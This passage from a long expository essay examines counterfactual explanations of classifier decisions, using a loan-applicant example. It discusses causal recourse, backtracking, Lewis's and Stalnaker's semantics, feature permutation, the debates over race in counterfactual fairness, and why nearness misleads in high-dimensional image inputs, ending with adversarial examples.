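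Their alternative uses a structural causal model, which has one equation for each feature. The equation computes the feature from its causes and a background term. Working out what an action would do then takes three steps, which come from Pearl:

1. Use the person's actual features to infer her background terms. Our applicant has 20 in savings, and 0.3 × 50 accounts for 15, so the term is 5.
2. Replace the equation for the feature she acts on with its new value, here "salary = 60".
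3. Recompute everything else. Her savings become 0.3 × 60 + 5 = 23, and her score is 60 + 46 = 106.

Karimi and colleagues search for the set of actions that changes the decision with the least effort. They prove that someone who changes just the features in an ordinary counterfactual explanation can generally be sure of reaching the input it describes only if those features affect no others. Otherwise, she must also act on the affected features to hold them fixed, which may be difficult or impossible.

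An action can change an equation without replacing it completely. Someone who borrows money from her family adds to her savings but can still save 30% of her salary. The model also separates features that a person can change directly, such as a bank balance, from those that change only through their causes, such as a credit score.

Karimi and colleagues tested how much difference this makes on part of a German credit dataset, using a classifier that predicts which customers are risky. They assumed that gender and age influence the size of a loan and that its size influences the repayment period, and estimated these effects by linear regression. The classifier rated a 32-year-old man with a loan of $1,938 over 24 months as risky. Under the nearest counterfactual explanation, he would wait six years. Under the causal method, he would wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten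 the repayment period to 22 months. The causal recommendation takes 42% less effort by the paper's measure, which divides each change by the feature's range.

For 50 people whom the classifier had rated as risky, the actions from ordinary explanations took on average 39% more effort (± 24%) than the causal ones when the classifier was a logistic regression, and 65% more (± 8%) when it was a decision tree.

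The direction of this result was certain in advance because the causal search also considers the actions that ordinary explanations recommend, so the easiest action it finds cannot take more effort than theirs. The experiment measures how much effort people would avoid if the assumed causal model were right, but it does not test that model. With the wrong equations, the method could recommend something easy that doesn't work. Von Kügelgen and colleagues add that we usually cannot determine from a classifier's training data alone what an intervention would have done for a particular person. Work on this problem continues, for instance in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026).

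### Tracing the difference back

Backtracking keeps all the equations and lets the background terms differ. In our example, raising the background term for salary by 1 adds 1.6 to the score, because savings also rise by 0.3 and count double. Raising the background term for savings by 1 adds 2. If we measure the total change by adding up the sizes of the changes in the two terms, the smallest change that gets her accepted is in savings alone. So if the bank had accepted her, she would have had the same salary and £8,000 more in savings from a source other than her salary.

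The answer depends heavily on how we measure closeness. Von Kügelgen and colleagues measure it by assigning a probability to each alternative set of background terms, and their main example uses a bell curve centred on the actual values. The most probable alternative is then the one with the smallest sum of squared changes, which favours dividing the difference among the terms. If the curve is equally wide for both terms, our applicant's salary would have been about £3,900 higher and the background term for her savings about £4,900 higher. If we think salaries vary far more easily than the other sources of savings, nearly all the difference would be in salary.

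An input-level search that may change either feature would also give a salary of 50 and savings of 28, because a unit of savings adds 2 to the score and a unit of salary adds only 1. This agreement depends on the bank's rule. If the bank multiplied savings by 1.2 instead of 2, the input-level search would still change savings, since 1.2 is more than 1. But backtracking would raise salary, because a unit of the salary term would add 1.36 once the resulting rise in savings is counted. Von Kügelgen and colleagues say that Wachter's method neither backtracks nor intervenes, because it leaves the remaining features at their actual values.

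Backtracking can also fail to give an answer. If savings were exactly 0.3 × salary, with no background term, no change in the background could produce a salary of 66 with savings of 20. An intervention can always produce that combination, because it may override an equation. Von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch a method that allows both kinds of change and weighs overridden equations against changes in the background.

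Backtracking requires less knowledge in one respect, because its answers depend only on how the background terms determine the features, not on which feature causes which. Models in which salary causes savings, savings cause salary, or something else causes both can all give the same backtracking answers. So the applicant can't learn from backtracking whether a pay rise would increase her savings.

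### Miracles and interventions

The three policies resemble three of the worlds that Lewis compared in the Nixon story. Letting savings follow resembles the world he preferred, where one small miracle brings about the "if" part and later events follow the laws of nature. Freezing savings resembles adding a second miracle to preserve a similarity, such as making the signal vanish on its way to the rockets. Backtracking avoids miracles by changing the past. So, by Lewis's priorities, it is false that she would still have had £20,000 in savings if she had earned £66,000.

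Pearl objected to Lewis's miracles and replaced them with interventions on equations. But an intervention still breaks a law locally and keeps the background fixed, so both accounts reject backtracking. Von Kügelgen and colleagues illustrate the difference between intervening and backtracking with Pearl's example of a firing squad. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. If we intervene only to stop the first rifleman from shooting, the captain still signals, the second rifleman still shoots, and the prisoner still dies. If we backtrack, the first rifleman did not shoot because the captain did not signal, and the captain did not signal because the court gave no order. The second rifleman therefore did not shoot either, and the prisoner lives.

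As Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues explain, David Galles and Pearl showed how to compute a similarity ordering from interventions, in which a world is closer to the actual one if it takes fewer local interventions to reach. Setting our applicant's salary to 66 takes one intervention, and her savings rise to 24.8 as a result. Keeping her savings at 20 takes a second intervention to stop that rise. The input-level explanation, which changes only her salary, therefore changes fewer features but requires more interventions.

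Joseph Halpern later showed that causal models without loops correspond exactly to a subclass of Lewis's structures. With loops, the correspondence can fail even if the equations always have exactly one solution. So for a loop-free example like the applicant's salary and savings, we can treat Pearl's account as a version of Lewis's in which the similarity order comes from equations that someone still has to supply.

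Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues work in the opposite direction and use no interventions. Under their ordering, supposing a higher salary does not determine what happens to the applicant's savings, just as pressing key 3 did not determine whether the video game character would jump. Adding "and the savings rule still holds" to the "if" part gives the causal answer.

They prove that their language can express Halpern's definition of an actual cause (what caused a particular event), which he had stated in terms of interventions. One drawback is that centering no longer fully holds, because a world with the same facts, all the actual rules and one extra rule counts as just as close to the actual world as the actual world itself.

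### Inputs that nobody has

Freezing features often means running a model on combinations that were rare or absent in its training data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, examined how such inputs affect explanations. A common way to measure a feature's importance is to shuffle its values among the people in a dataset and see how much worse the model's predictions become. Each person then has somebody else's value for that feature and their own values for the rest. If a model uses both gender and pregnancy, and the dataset has equal numbers of men and women, shuffling pregnancy will test the model on about as many pregnant men as pregnant women.

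Hooker and Mentch simulated data for which they knew the correct ranking of the features. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1 and the others had weights between 0 and 1.5. They trained linear models, small neural networks and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. When all the features were independent, the three kinds of model ranked them in the same order. Then they gave two of the features with weight 1 a correlation of 0.9. The linear models still ranked the features correctly, but the forests and networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three features with weight 1, and often above a feature with weight 1.2. More training data removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

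A smaller simulation shows the cause. The outcome depended on x₁ and not on x₂, but the two were strongly correlated, so the data contained almost no cases where one was high and the other low. The forest's predictions roughly followed x₁ where there were data, but elsewhere they also depended on x₂. At a point outside the data, "if x₂ had been different and x₁ the same, the forest's output would have been different" may be true of the forest, even though x₂ has no effect on the real outcome.

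This affects explanations of individual decisions too. Some analysts plot how a model's output for one person changes as they vary one feature and freeze the others. Each point on the curve is the answer to a ceteris paribus question. Hooker and Mentch found that these curves were far from the true relationship for the neural networks trained on correlated features.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, report that the problem also affects SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the features. Their examples of impossible people include retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. They propose to replace a feature only with values that are plausible given the rest. One of their methods has four steps:

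1. Convert each feature to a bell-shaped scale.
2. Predict the chosen feature from the others.
3. Shuffle only the prediction errors among the people, and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

The new data follow the same distribution as the old if a Gaussian copula, a model based on the bell curve, describes how the features depend on one another.

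The restriction also changes what the result means. One measure of the importance of feature j is

τ = ½ E[(g(X′ⱼ, X₋ⱼ) − g(X))²]

Here X is a random person's features, X₋ⱼ is all of them except feature j, and X′ⱼ is a replacement value for feature j. The model is g, and E is the average over people and replacements. If the replacement can come from anyone in the population, τ is zero exactly when the model ignores the feature. If the replacement must fit the person's other features, τ measures what the feature contributes beyond the others.

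Suppose every applicant's savings were exactly 0.3 × salary + 5. An applicant with savings of 20 could then only have a salary of 50, so the restricted measure would give salary an importance of zero even though the bank's rule uses it. To find out whether the rule uses salary, an auditor has to test combinations of salary and savings that no applicant has. Someone who wants to know how the outcome depends on salary in the real population should not rely on a model's output for those combinations.

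### Changing race or gender and nothing else

The hardest disputes over what to hold fixed concern discrimination. According to Phenomenal World (2019), Pearl cites a US court that said the central question in such cases is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". In 2020 the Supreme Court said its test for sex discrimination "directs us to change one thing at a time".

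Experimenters try to do this with audit studies. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a famous one in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this way of defining discrimination is mistaken. Her title refers to a comedy sketch in which Murphy wears white makeup to find out how New York treats a white man. She accepts that we can imagine such a switch, but she rejects the idea that race is a separate property that we could change while the person otherwise stays the same. On the constructivist view she defends, slavery, colonization, segregation and other practices created racial categories,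 and those categories affect what a person's other traits mean to people. In an example from Mossé and colleagues, a Black man named Jamal has a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university. If we change his race to white but keep his name and degree, they no longer have the same social meaning. For Kohler-Hausmann, calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so we cannot detect discrimination without a view of what makes it wrong.

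Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply this objection to machine learning. They consider the claim that Nora, who was refused a loan, would have got it if she had not been Latina. To evaluate this claim, someone has to decide what being Latina consists of and which non-Latina version of Nora is most similar to the actual one. They argue that changing her race alone seems to presuppose that race is a physical attribute, a view they reject. They ask designers to state and defend their assumptions about what race is and which worlds count as similar, and to say whom they consulted.

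Kusner and colleagues' well-known 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness, as Kasirzadeh and Smart quote it, holds the background terms fixed and intervenes on race, so any features that race influences may change. In the example of a law school that predicts students' grades, a different race could therefore also mean different exam scores. Kasirzadeh and Smart's criticism that a person's other features are assumed to stay the same thus fits this definition less well than it fits some other methods. They also ask how we know which features do not depend on race, and that question does apply here.

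Defenders of causal methods have proposed changing something narrower than race. Greiner and Rubin suggest changing the decision-maker's perception of race. Sen and Wasow treat race as a bundle of components and ask whether any of them causes worse treatment. Weinberger suggests changing signals of race, such as names. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), most of the causal inference literature defines the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, and researchers commonly equate this with the legal concept of disparate treatment. If they are right to do so, studies of perceived race could establish or discredit claims of discrimination in court.

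Mossé and colleagues think these replies do not solve the problem, and they offer another. They compare race to colour. Suppose someone trains a bird to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson object. We can say the bird pecked because the object was crimson or because it was red. Changing the object from red to another colour also changes its shade, but redness can still be a cause. Similarly, they treat race as a high-level property made up of lower-level attributes and social relations. Changing someone's race then means changing some of those constituents, and race causes worse treatment if such a change alters the treatment.

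This answers the objection that a cause must be separable from what constitutes it, but it leaves open what constitutes race. The modeller has to list the constituents, and the list determines which features change with race and which stay in Γ. For example, the modeller holds a degree from Howard University fixed unless it is on the list. A change of race may also correspond to any of several changes in the constituents, and these may lead to different decisions. Mossé and colleagues accept that these choices involve moral judgement and see it as an advantage that their framework makes the choices explicit.

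For a classifier, changing Alice's gender is well defined if the bank's records have a field for it, and the logical bias test correctly shows whether changing that field alters the decision on her. The constructivist objection applies to what we conclude from the result. Suppose that lenders in Alice's city refused women mortgages for years, and that this is partly why she rents. A classifier that ignores the gender field but refuses people who rent would pass the test, because the test holds renting fixed.

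### Matching the policy to the question

The three policies need different information and suit different purposes:

| Policy | What stays fixed | Question it answers | What we need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the other features | all other input values | What does the model compute? | the model |
| Let the effects follow | the background terms and the other causal laws | What could a person do to get another decision? | the model and the causal equations |
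| Backtrack | the causal laws | What would have explained another outcome? | the model, how background terms determine the features, and a measure of closeness |

Our applicant might want any of these answers. If she wants to check the bank's arithmetic, £66,000 is the right figure, because anyone can put that salary and her actual savings into the rule. If she is deciding whether to take a new job, she should aim for £60,000, provided she keeps saving as before. If she suspects the bank made a mistake, the missing £8,000 in savings gives her a reason to check whether the bank overlooked an account.

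## When there is no single closest input

The applicant in the previous section needed a salary of £66,000 if her savings stayed at £20,000, because the bank accepted any score of at least 106. Suppose the bank instead requires a score above 106. A salary of exactly £66,000 is now too low, and for any higher salary, a slightly lower one would also have been enough, so no accepted input is the closest to hers.

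There may be no closest accepted input, or there may be several, and some candidates may not be comparable with each other, even though the phrase "the closest accepted input" implies otherwise.

### Ever closer inputs

The limit assumption is that whenever some world satisfies A, there are closest worlds that satisfy A. Lewis rejected it with the example of a printed line one inch long. No world where the line is longer than an inch is closest to the actual world, because for any length over an inch, there is a shorter one that is also over an inch and closer to the actual length.

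Under the simple rule for counterfactuals, "if A had been true, B would have been true" is true if B holds at all the closest A-worlds. When there are no closest A-worlds, this rule makes every counterfactual with A as its antecedent true, including "If the bank had accepted her, she would have earned a million pounds." Lewis (1981), in *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals*, calls this kind of result absurd.

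His own truth condition avoids it, because a counterfactual needs only one suitable sphere to be true. Suppose that only her salary can vary and that the bank accepts salaries above £66,000. The salaries within £16,500 of her actual £50,000 form a sphere, and the accepted salaries in it go no higher than £66,500. So "If the bank had accepted her, she would have earned less than £67,000" is true. "If the bank had accepted her, she would have earned exactly £66,500" is false, because any sphere that contains this salary also contains lower ones that the bank accepts.

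By the same reasoning, she would have earned less than £66,100, less than £66,010, less than £66,001, and so on without end. Each sentence is true, but no salary above £66,000 fits them all. John Pollock and Hans Herzberger took this as a reason to keep the limit assumption, because the assumption guarantees that all the consequences of a supposition can be true together, even if there are infinitely many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* adds that the matching sentences about Lewis's line don't seem like they could all be true. The problem matters less for explanations of decisions, because an applicant hears only finitely many such sentences, and some salary always fits a finite list.

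Stalnaker kept the limit assumption and replied that tiny differences usually don't count towards similarity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Constraints on Similarity*, he thought that if every difference did count, supposing merely that the line was "more than an inch long" would be inappropriate, as would speaking of the shortest line longer than an inch. If the bank records salaries in whole pounds, the closest accepted salary is £66,001.

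The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* points out that the limit assumption always holds when there are finitely many worlds. A computer can store only finitely many numbers, so there is technically always a closest accepted input. But in the usual 64-bit format, the next number after 66 differs from it only in the fourteenth decimal place, a gap set by how computers store numbers and not by anything about lending.

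Lewis doubted that ignoring small differences would always help, because the limit assumption can fail even when every difference is all-or-nothing. If infinitely many independent conditions hold, there is no closest world where infinitely many of them fail, because restoring any one failed condition gives a closer world where infinitely many still fail. This cannot happen to a classifier with finitely many features if we measure closeness by Hamming distance. The number of changed features is a whole number, so some accepted input always has the smallest number, even when the features are continuous.

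### The margin becomes part of the answer

Software that measures the size of a change can avoid the problem by searching for a score of at least 106 plus a small margin. A closest accepted salary then exists again. With a margin of 1 it is £67,000, with 0.1 it is £66,100, and with 0.0001 it is £66,000.10. The bank's rule is the same in all three cases, so if two programs give an applicant different salaries, the difference may come only from their margins.

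In their experiments on ReLU networks, Ignatiev and colleagues set their solver to count a decision as changed only if another class's score was ahead by at least 10⁻⁴. They allowed the solver numerical errors of up to 10⁻⁸, far smaller than this margin, and checked every altered input by running it through the original network.

A margin also limits what a solver shows when it finds no change. The result means only that no value of a free feature undoes the new decision by at least the margin. The solver would miss a value that puts another class ahead by 0.00005.

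The method of Wachter and colleagues has a similar setting, because someone has to decide when the output is "close enough" to the desired one. The library version that Ignatiev and colleagues tested tries five values of λ, from 0.1 to 1,000. It aims for a probability of 1 instead of stopping at the decision boundary, so it may change the input more than necessary.

### Infinitely many ties

Hamming distance guarantees that closest inputs exist, but there can be infinitely many of them. If only the applicant's salary changes, £67,000 and £5 million are equally close to £50,000. Raising only her savings to any amount above £28,000 also changes one feature, so those inputs are equally close too.

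Lewis's theory requires a conclusion to hold at all the tied inputs. Stalnaker says that exactly one world is closest, but that our standards of similarity may not determine which. He therefore treats ties as a kind of vagueness, using a method called supervaluation. A sentence is true if it comes out true however we break the ties, false if it comes out false however we break them, and otherwise indeterminate. The two theories give these verdicts on what would have been the case if the bank had accepted her:

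| Claim | Lewis | Stalnaker |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one feature would have been different | true | true |
| Her salary would have been higher | false | indeterminate |
| Her salary would not have been higher | false | indeterminate |
| At least one of the previous two claims is true | false | true |

Lewis explains that when there are finitely many worlds, the theories always agree about which counterfactuals are definitely true. They disagree about the rest. Lewis's best-known example concerns the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? Neither answer seems true, which favours Lewis's theory. But when nobody flips a fair coin, most people say there is a 50% chance that it would have landed heads if someone had. That is hard to explain if, as Lewis holds, "If the coin had been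 flipped, it would have landed heads" is simply false.

Suppose the software reports only one of the tied inputs, with a salary of £67,000. "Had you earned £67,000, the bank would have accepted you" is true on both theories despite the tie, because the sentence names the salary and the savings stay fixed. But the report could give the impression that she needed to earn £67,000, when any of the tied inputs would have been enough. Lewis counts a "might" sentence as true if its conclusion holds at at least one of the closest worlds, so the report shows only that she *might* have earned £67,000 if the bank had accepted her.

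Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) build this weaker claim into a formal requirement in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*. Their example is a hiring system where an applicant gets an offer if her job field and gender match what the recruiter secretly chose. Under the requirement, whenever she gets no offer, she must know of some attributes with which she might have got one. She can know this if she sees the recruiter's choice afterwards. Otherwise, she knows only that she should have done something differently. Because "might" requires only one of the closest cases to end in an offer, the requirement can be met even when several cases are equally close, but it does not guarantee that every equally small change would have led to an offer.

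The choice among tied inputs can depend on details that have nothing to do with the applicant. When Ignatiev and colleagues ran DiCE on tree ensembles, it drew 1,000 random samples using a seed they calculated partly from the record number. Two people with the same features but different record numbers could therefore have received different explanations.

Their algorithm can return different supports for the same change, depending on the order in which it tests the features. Suppose a bank requires a job and either a property or a guarantor, and it refuses an unemployed applicant who has both a property and a guarantor. If she gets a job, she needs only one of the other two. If the algorithm tests her property first, it releases the property and her guarantor becomes the support. The reverse order makes her property the support. Both supports are correct, but an applicant who sees only one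 may think she has to keep that feature.

### Closeness on two scales

Counting changes favours one huge change over two tiny ones, while adding up their sizes may favour many small changes. A multi-objective explainer keeps these criteria separate. It discards an input if another accepted input is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, and it returns the rest.

Suppose the bank's model accepts only three of the inputs under consideration:

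| Input | Features changed | Number of changes | Total size of changes | Salary higher? | Savings higher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | salary, savings, sum requested | 3 | 1 | yes | yes |
| b | savings | 1 | 3 | no | yes |
| c | salary, sum requested | 2 | 4 | yes | no |

Input b beats c on both criteria, but a neither beats nor loses to either of them. The closest accepted inputs are therefore a and b. Savings are higher in both, so if the model had accepted her, her savings would have been higher. Salary is higher in a, so her salary might have been higher.

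It does not follow that if the model had accepted her and her salary had been higher, her savings would have been higher too. The condition about salary excludes b, which was the only input closer than c. The closest inputs are now a and c, and in c her savings are unchanged, so the conclusion is false.

Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues had to give up this inference, which Boylan and Schultheis call Strengthening with a Possibility in *How Strong is a Counterfactual?* In their example, a student would have passed modal logic if she had taken it, and Joe might have been the teacher. The inference lets us conclude that she would have passed if she had taken it with Joe. Boylan and Schultheis think this inference can also fail in ordinary language, and they use a game of independent dice rolls to argue for this.

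The failure also means that software using separate criteria has to search again when the applicant adds a condition, rather than filter the options it has already found. Suppose the explainer shows her a and b, and she asks to see only options where her salary rises. Filtering the list leaves only a, but a new search that includes her condition gives a and c. If the software used a single distance and returned every tied input, filtering and searching again would give the same options whenever at least one option on the original list met her condition.

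Yes-or-no features can produce the same problem. Pollock imagined three switches and two lights, all off. Light 1 comes on if switch 1 is up, or if switches 2 and 3 are both up. Light 2 comes on if switch 1 or switch 2 is up. If light 2 were on, switch 3 would still be down, and light 1 might be on. Under maximal supersets, it does not follow that switch 3 would be down if both lights were on, because raising switches 2 and 3 is one of the minimal ways to turn on both. If we count changes instead, the conclusion is true, because raising switch 1 takes only one change. Pollock rejected the inference, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers have discussed his example, perhaps because it is too complicated to produce clear intuitions.

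Lewis thought this disagreement was smaller than it seems. He treated the worlds that Pollock says we cannot compare as ranked by several complete orderings, with no decision about which ordering is right. With finitely many worlds, a counterfactual is true on a partial ordering exactly when it is true on every complete ordering that fills in the missing comparisons.

In any complete ordering that puts input a closer than input c, the conclusion about her savings is true. In the others, b is the only closest accepted input, so it is false that her salary might have been higher. No single complete ordering therefore makes the premises true and the conclusion false. The partial ordering does, because it combines the "might" from one complete ordering with the exception from another.

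Partial orderings also complicate the limit assumption. Suppose the bank that requires a score above 106 also accepts anyone with a guarantor, and that we treat a guarantor and a pay rise as incomparable changes. Getting a guarantor is then a closest change, but no pay rise is, because for any pay rise that is large enough, a smaller one is too. If we check only the closest inputs, we conclude that she would have had a guarantor if the bank had accepted her, even though a pay rise would also have worked.

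Lewis's 1981 truth condition avoids this mistake by requiring that, for every A-world, B holds at some A-world at least as close and at every A-world at least as close as that one. Every accepted input at least as close as the one with a salary of £67,000 and no guarantor also has no guarantor, so the sentence is false. The existence of some closest input is therefore not enough. In *The Limit Assumption*, Kaufmann (2017) argues that no single version of the assumption is correct, because the right one depends on the structure of the model.

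Most explainers avoid partial orderings by combining the criteria into one score. If we add the two numbers for each input, a and b tie at 4. If we give the number of changes double weight, b is closer, with a score of 5 against 7 for a. If we give the size of the changes double weight, the scores are reversed and a is closer. Explainers can also rank the criteria. To choose among DiCE's results for different target classes on the tree ensembles, Ignatiev and colleagues took the input with the fewest changes and used the size of the changes only to break ties. That rule would always choose b over a.

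Kroedel and Huber, in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, argue that Arrow's impossibility theorem limits any such merging. The theorem, which Kenneth Arrow proved about voting, says that with three or more options, no rule for combining several rankings into one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. These include that no single ranking always determines the result, and that the order of two options depends only on how the individual rankings order those two. Kroedel and Huber treat the respects in which worlds can be similar as the voters. A distance function can avoid the theorem by using the sizes of the differences as well as their order, but then somebody has to decide how to weigh one kind of difference against another.

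### Explainers that disagree

Explainers make these choices differently, so their answers differ. In the tests by Ignatiev and colleagues, DiCE changed about two features on average for the ReLU networks, while the library version of Wachter and colleagues' method changed about twenty, so the two must often have returned different inputs. But these averages don't show how often two explainers point to different features. A change to twenty features may include both that DiCE changed, while two explainers that each change two features may have none in common.

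Unnecessary changes account for part of the difference. Ignatiev and colleagues found that 82.6% of the altered inputs from Wachter and colleagues' method for the networks included at least one change that the new decision did not need, compared with 9.2% for DiCE and 6.1% for Growing Spheres. But only 18.7% of the changes in the affected inputs from Wachter and colleagues' method were unnecessary, so removing them would still leave far more changes than DiCE usually makes. Most of the difference probably comes from what the methods are designed to minimise.

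Explainers can also differ in whether they find a counterfactual at all. For 398 of the 3,755 network predictions, the library version of Wachter and colleagues' method returned no input that passed a check against the network. Growing Spheres failed in 63 cases. DiCE and the new algorithm succeeded in all of them, so a failed search does not show that nothing would have changed the decision.

When several explainers return valid inputs, their answers are compatible, because the model would have decided differently on each input. The answers conflict only if each explainer presents its own input as the closest, and to settle that we have to choose a measure of closeness.

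### A finer grid changes the answer

Rounding continuous features to a grid avoids infinitely many inputs, so closest inputs exist, but some rules then give answers that depend on the grid. One example is Delkos and Girlando's disagreement update, which is defined only for finite models. Under this rule, splitting one world in two by the colour of a fuse could break a tie, and a finer grid splits worlds in the same way.

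Suppose a bank accepts anyone who has spent at least a year in their job or at least a year at their address. An applicant has just started a new job and moved house, so both values are zero. We measure closeness by Hamming distance, and Γ contains the conditions "she has been in her job for less than a year" and "she has been at her address for less than a year", along with their negations. If the bank had accepted her, would she have been in her job longer or at her address longer?

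The bank could record each period in whole years, with the values 0 and 1, or in half-years, with the values 0, ½ and 1. The three numbers in each weight count the inputs with zero, one and two changes where the statement is true:

| Values recorded | Weight of "a year in her job" | Weight of "a year at her address" | If the bank had accepted her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in whole years | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | either might have been different |
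| Job in half-years, address in whole years | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 2) | she would have had a year at her address |
| Job in whole years, address in half-years | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 1) | she would have had a year in her job |

In the second row, an applicant with a year at her address can have spent no time, half a year or a year in her job. The last two of these inputs each involve two changes, so the weight ends in 2. An applicant with a year in her job can have only one non-zero value for her address, so "a year in her job" holds at fewer inputs. It therefore counts as the more significant change, and the rule avoids it. The difference comes from the half-year value for the job, which has no effect on the bank's decision.

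Making both grids finer doesn't solve this. However many values we allow between zero and one year, the rule holds fixed whichever feature has more of them, and gives a tie only if both have the same number. Naive counting and maximal supersets give a tie on all three grids, because they compare which conditions change and ignore how many inputs satisfy each one. We could make the disagreement update less sensitive to the grid by using the inputs' total probability instead of their number, so that splitting a value into two would also split its probability. But then someone would have to decide how probable each combination of job and address is.

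## Why nearness misleads in high-dimensional inputs

Most of the loan models so far have had only a few features. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 150,528 features, because each pixel has three brightness values. Software can still find the image closest to the original that the classifier labels differently. But that image often looks exactly like the original, so a viewer can't learn anything from it about what the classifier responded to.

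### Almost equal distances

Choose two points at random from a cube with d dimensions and sides of length 1. In each dimension, the squared difference between them averages 1/6 and has a variance of 7/180. The squared distance is the sum of d such terms, so it averages d/6 and has a standard deviation of √(7d/180). Taking the square root gives a typical distance of about √(d/6), with a standard deviation of about 0.24 however large d is. The relative spread, which is the standard deviation divided by the typical distance, is therefore about 0.59/√d:

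| Dimensions | Typical distance | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.24 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 12.9 | 0.24 | 1.9% |
| 150,528 | 158.4 | 0.24 | 0.15% |

Extra dimensions make distances longer without making them vary more. If we compared one random image with a million others, the farthest would be less than 2% farther away than the nearest.

This effect is called distance concentration. Beyer and colleagues (1999) and Aggarwal and colleagues (2001) argued that it makes searching for a nearest neighbour meaningless. According to *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021), Beyer and colleagues call such a search unstable for a given small ε if most points are less than 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest one. For random images, this is true even with ε = 0.02.

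Using a different distance measure helps only a little. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) shows that, for uniform random data, distances that give less weight to large differences have more contrast. For example, summing absolute differences, as Wachter and colleagues do, gives a relative spread of about 0.71/√d, which for our images is 0.18% instead of 0.15%.

The usual reply is that real data have more structure than random points in a cube. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. If they varied in 100 ways, the same formula would give a spread of about 6%. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* notes that many datasets have such a low intrinsic dimension, and that nearest-neighbour classifiers still work reasonably well in high dimensions. Nearest-neighbour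 search can also work when the spread is small. In *The Curse Revisited* (2021), simulated noise made the relative differences between distances vanish in every setting, but in some settings the search was still very likely to identify a point's true neighbour.

This is a good defence of comparing photographs with each other, but a counterfactual search can usually use any list of pixel values, including those no camera would produce. It can therefore move in all 150,528 dimensions, even if photographs vary in only a few of them.

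### The closest image with a different label

Suppose a linear classifier distinguishes cats from dogs. It multiplies each of the image's 150,528 values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, then adds up the results and a constant. A total above zero means "dog". The values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, and a change of one step is too small to see.

If we shift every value by one step in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. If we choose the directions at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.015. With d features, the worst direction is √d times as effective as a typical random one. This factor is about three for ten features and 388 here.

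If the score is the logarithm of the odds, a shift of 5.9 can raise the probability of "dog" for a photograph of a cat from 5% to 95%. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong.

The cat's score starts at −2.95, so half of that shift is enough to reach the boundary. The closest image there depends on the distance:

| Distance | Smallest change that reaches the boundary |
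|---|---|
| Euclidean | every value moves by half a step |
| Sum of absolute differences | any helpful changes that add up to 295 |
| Hamming | 295 values move from one extreme to the other |

Under the Euclidean distance, the closest image is an adversarial example. Under the Hamming distance, it is the same cat with scattered coloured specks, provided enough values start at the appropriate extreme. Under the sum of absolute differences, these two images are equally close. None of the three distances ranks an image that looks more like a dog as closer.

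Real networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about why they have adversarial examples. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) summarises the main theories. Szegedy and colleagues placed these examples in improbable regions that neither the training data nor the test data cover. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the roughly linear behaviour of networks, as in the calculation above. Tanay and Griffin replied that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient, and pointed to decision boundaries tilted so that they pass close to the data. Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exploit real features of the training data that help predict the label but that people do not use.

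Freiesleben's own account combines the first and third theories. The training images fill a tiny part of the input space, and images with different labels are far apart. A search for an input very close to an image but with a different label will therefore probably find one unlike any in the training data, where the classifier is unreliable. This is less likely when the input has only a few meaningful features, because models extrapolate better and the features depend on each other in simpler ways.

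### A small miracle in the pixels

The closest image that our classifier labels "dog" still shows a cat, because a tiny change to the pixels was enough to change the label. So "if the classifier had said 'dog', the picture would have shown a dog" is false, though we expected it to be true. Fine's objection about Nixon's button is comparable, although it concerned history. The invisible change to the pixels corresponds to the small miracle that stops Nixon's missile.

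We can respond to this problem by looking for a better measure of distance between images, as Lewis looked for a better ordering of possible worlds, or by specifying what must stay the same, as Girard and Triplett did.

Lewis could set aside worlds where Nixon's button fails because he stipulated that it was in perfect working order, but nobody can stipulate this about a classifier. The altered cat breaks no law, since the classifier applies the same weights as always, and it reveals a real weakness. Someone who wants to know whether the system is safe should therefore want to see this image, but it doesn't help explain which visible features made the classifier output "cat".

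### Explanation or attack?

Wachter and colleagues recognised the problem in 2017. They called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name" and warned that counterfactuals could not yet reliably explain decisions about images. According to *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020), Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons why adversarial examples explain so little: the usual distance measures spread a change over many inputs, and the results are not real images, so they do not count as possible worlds.

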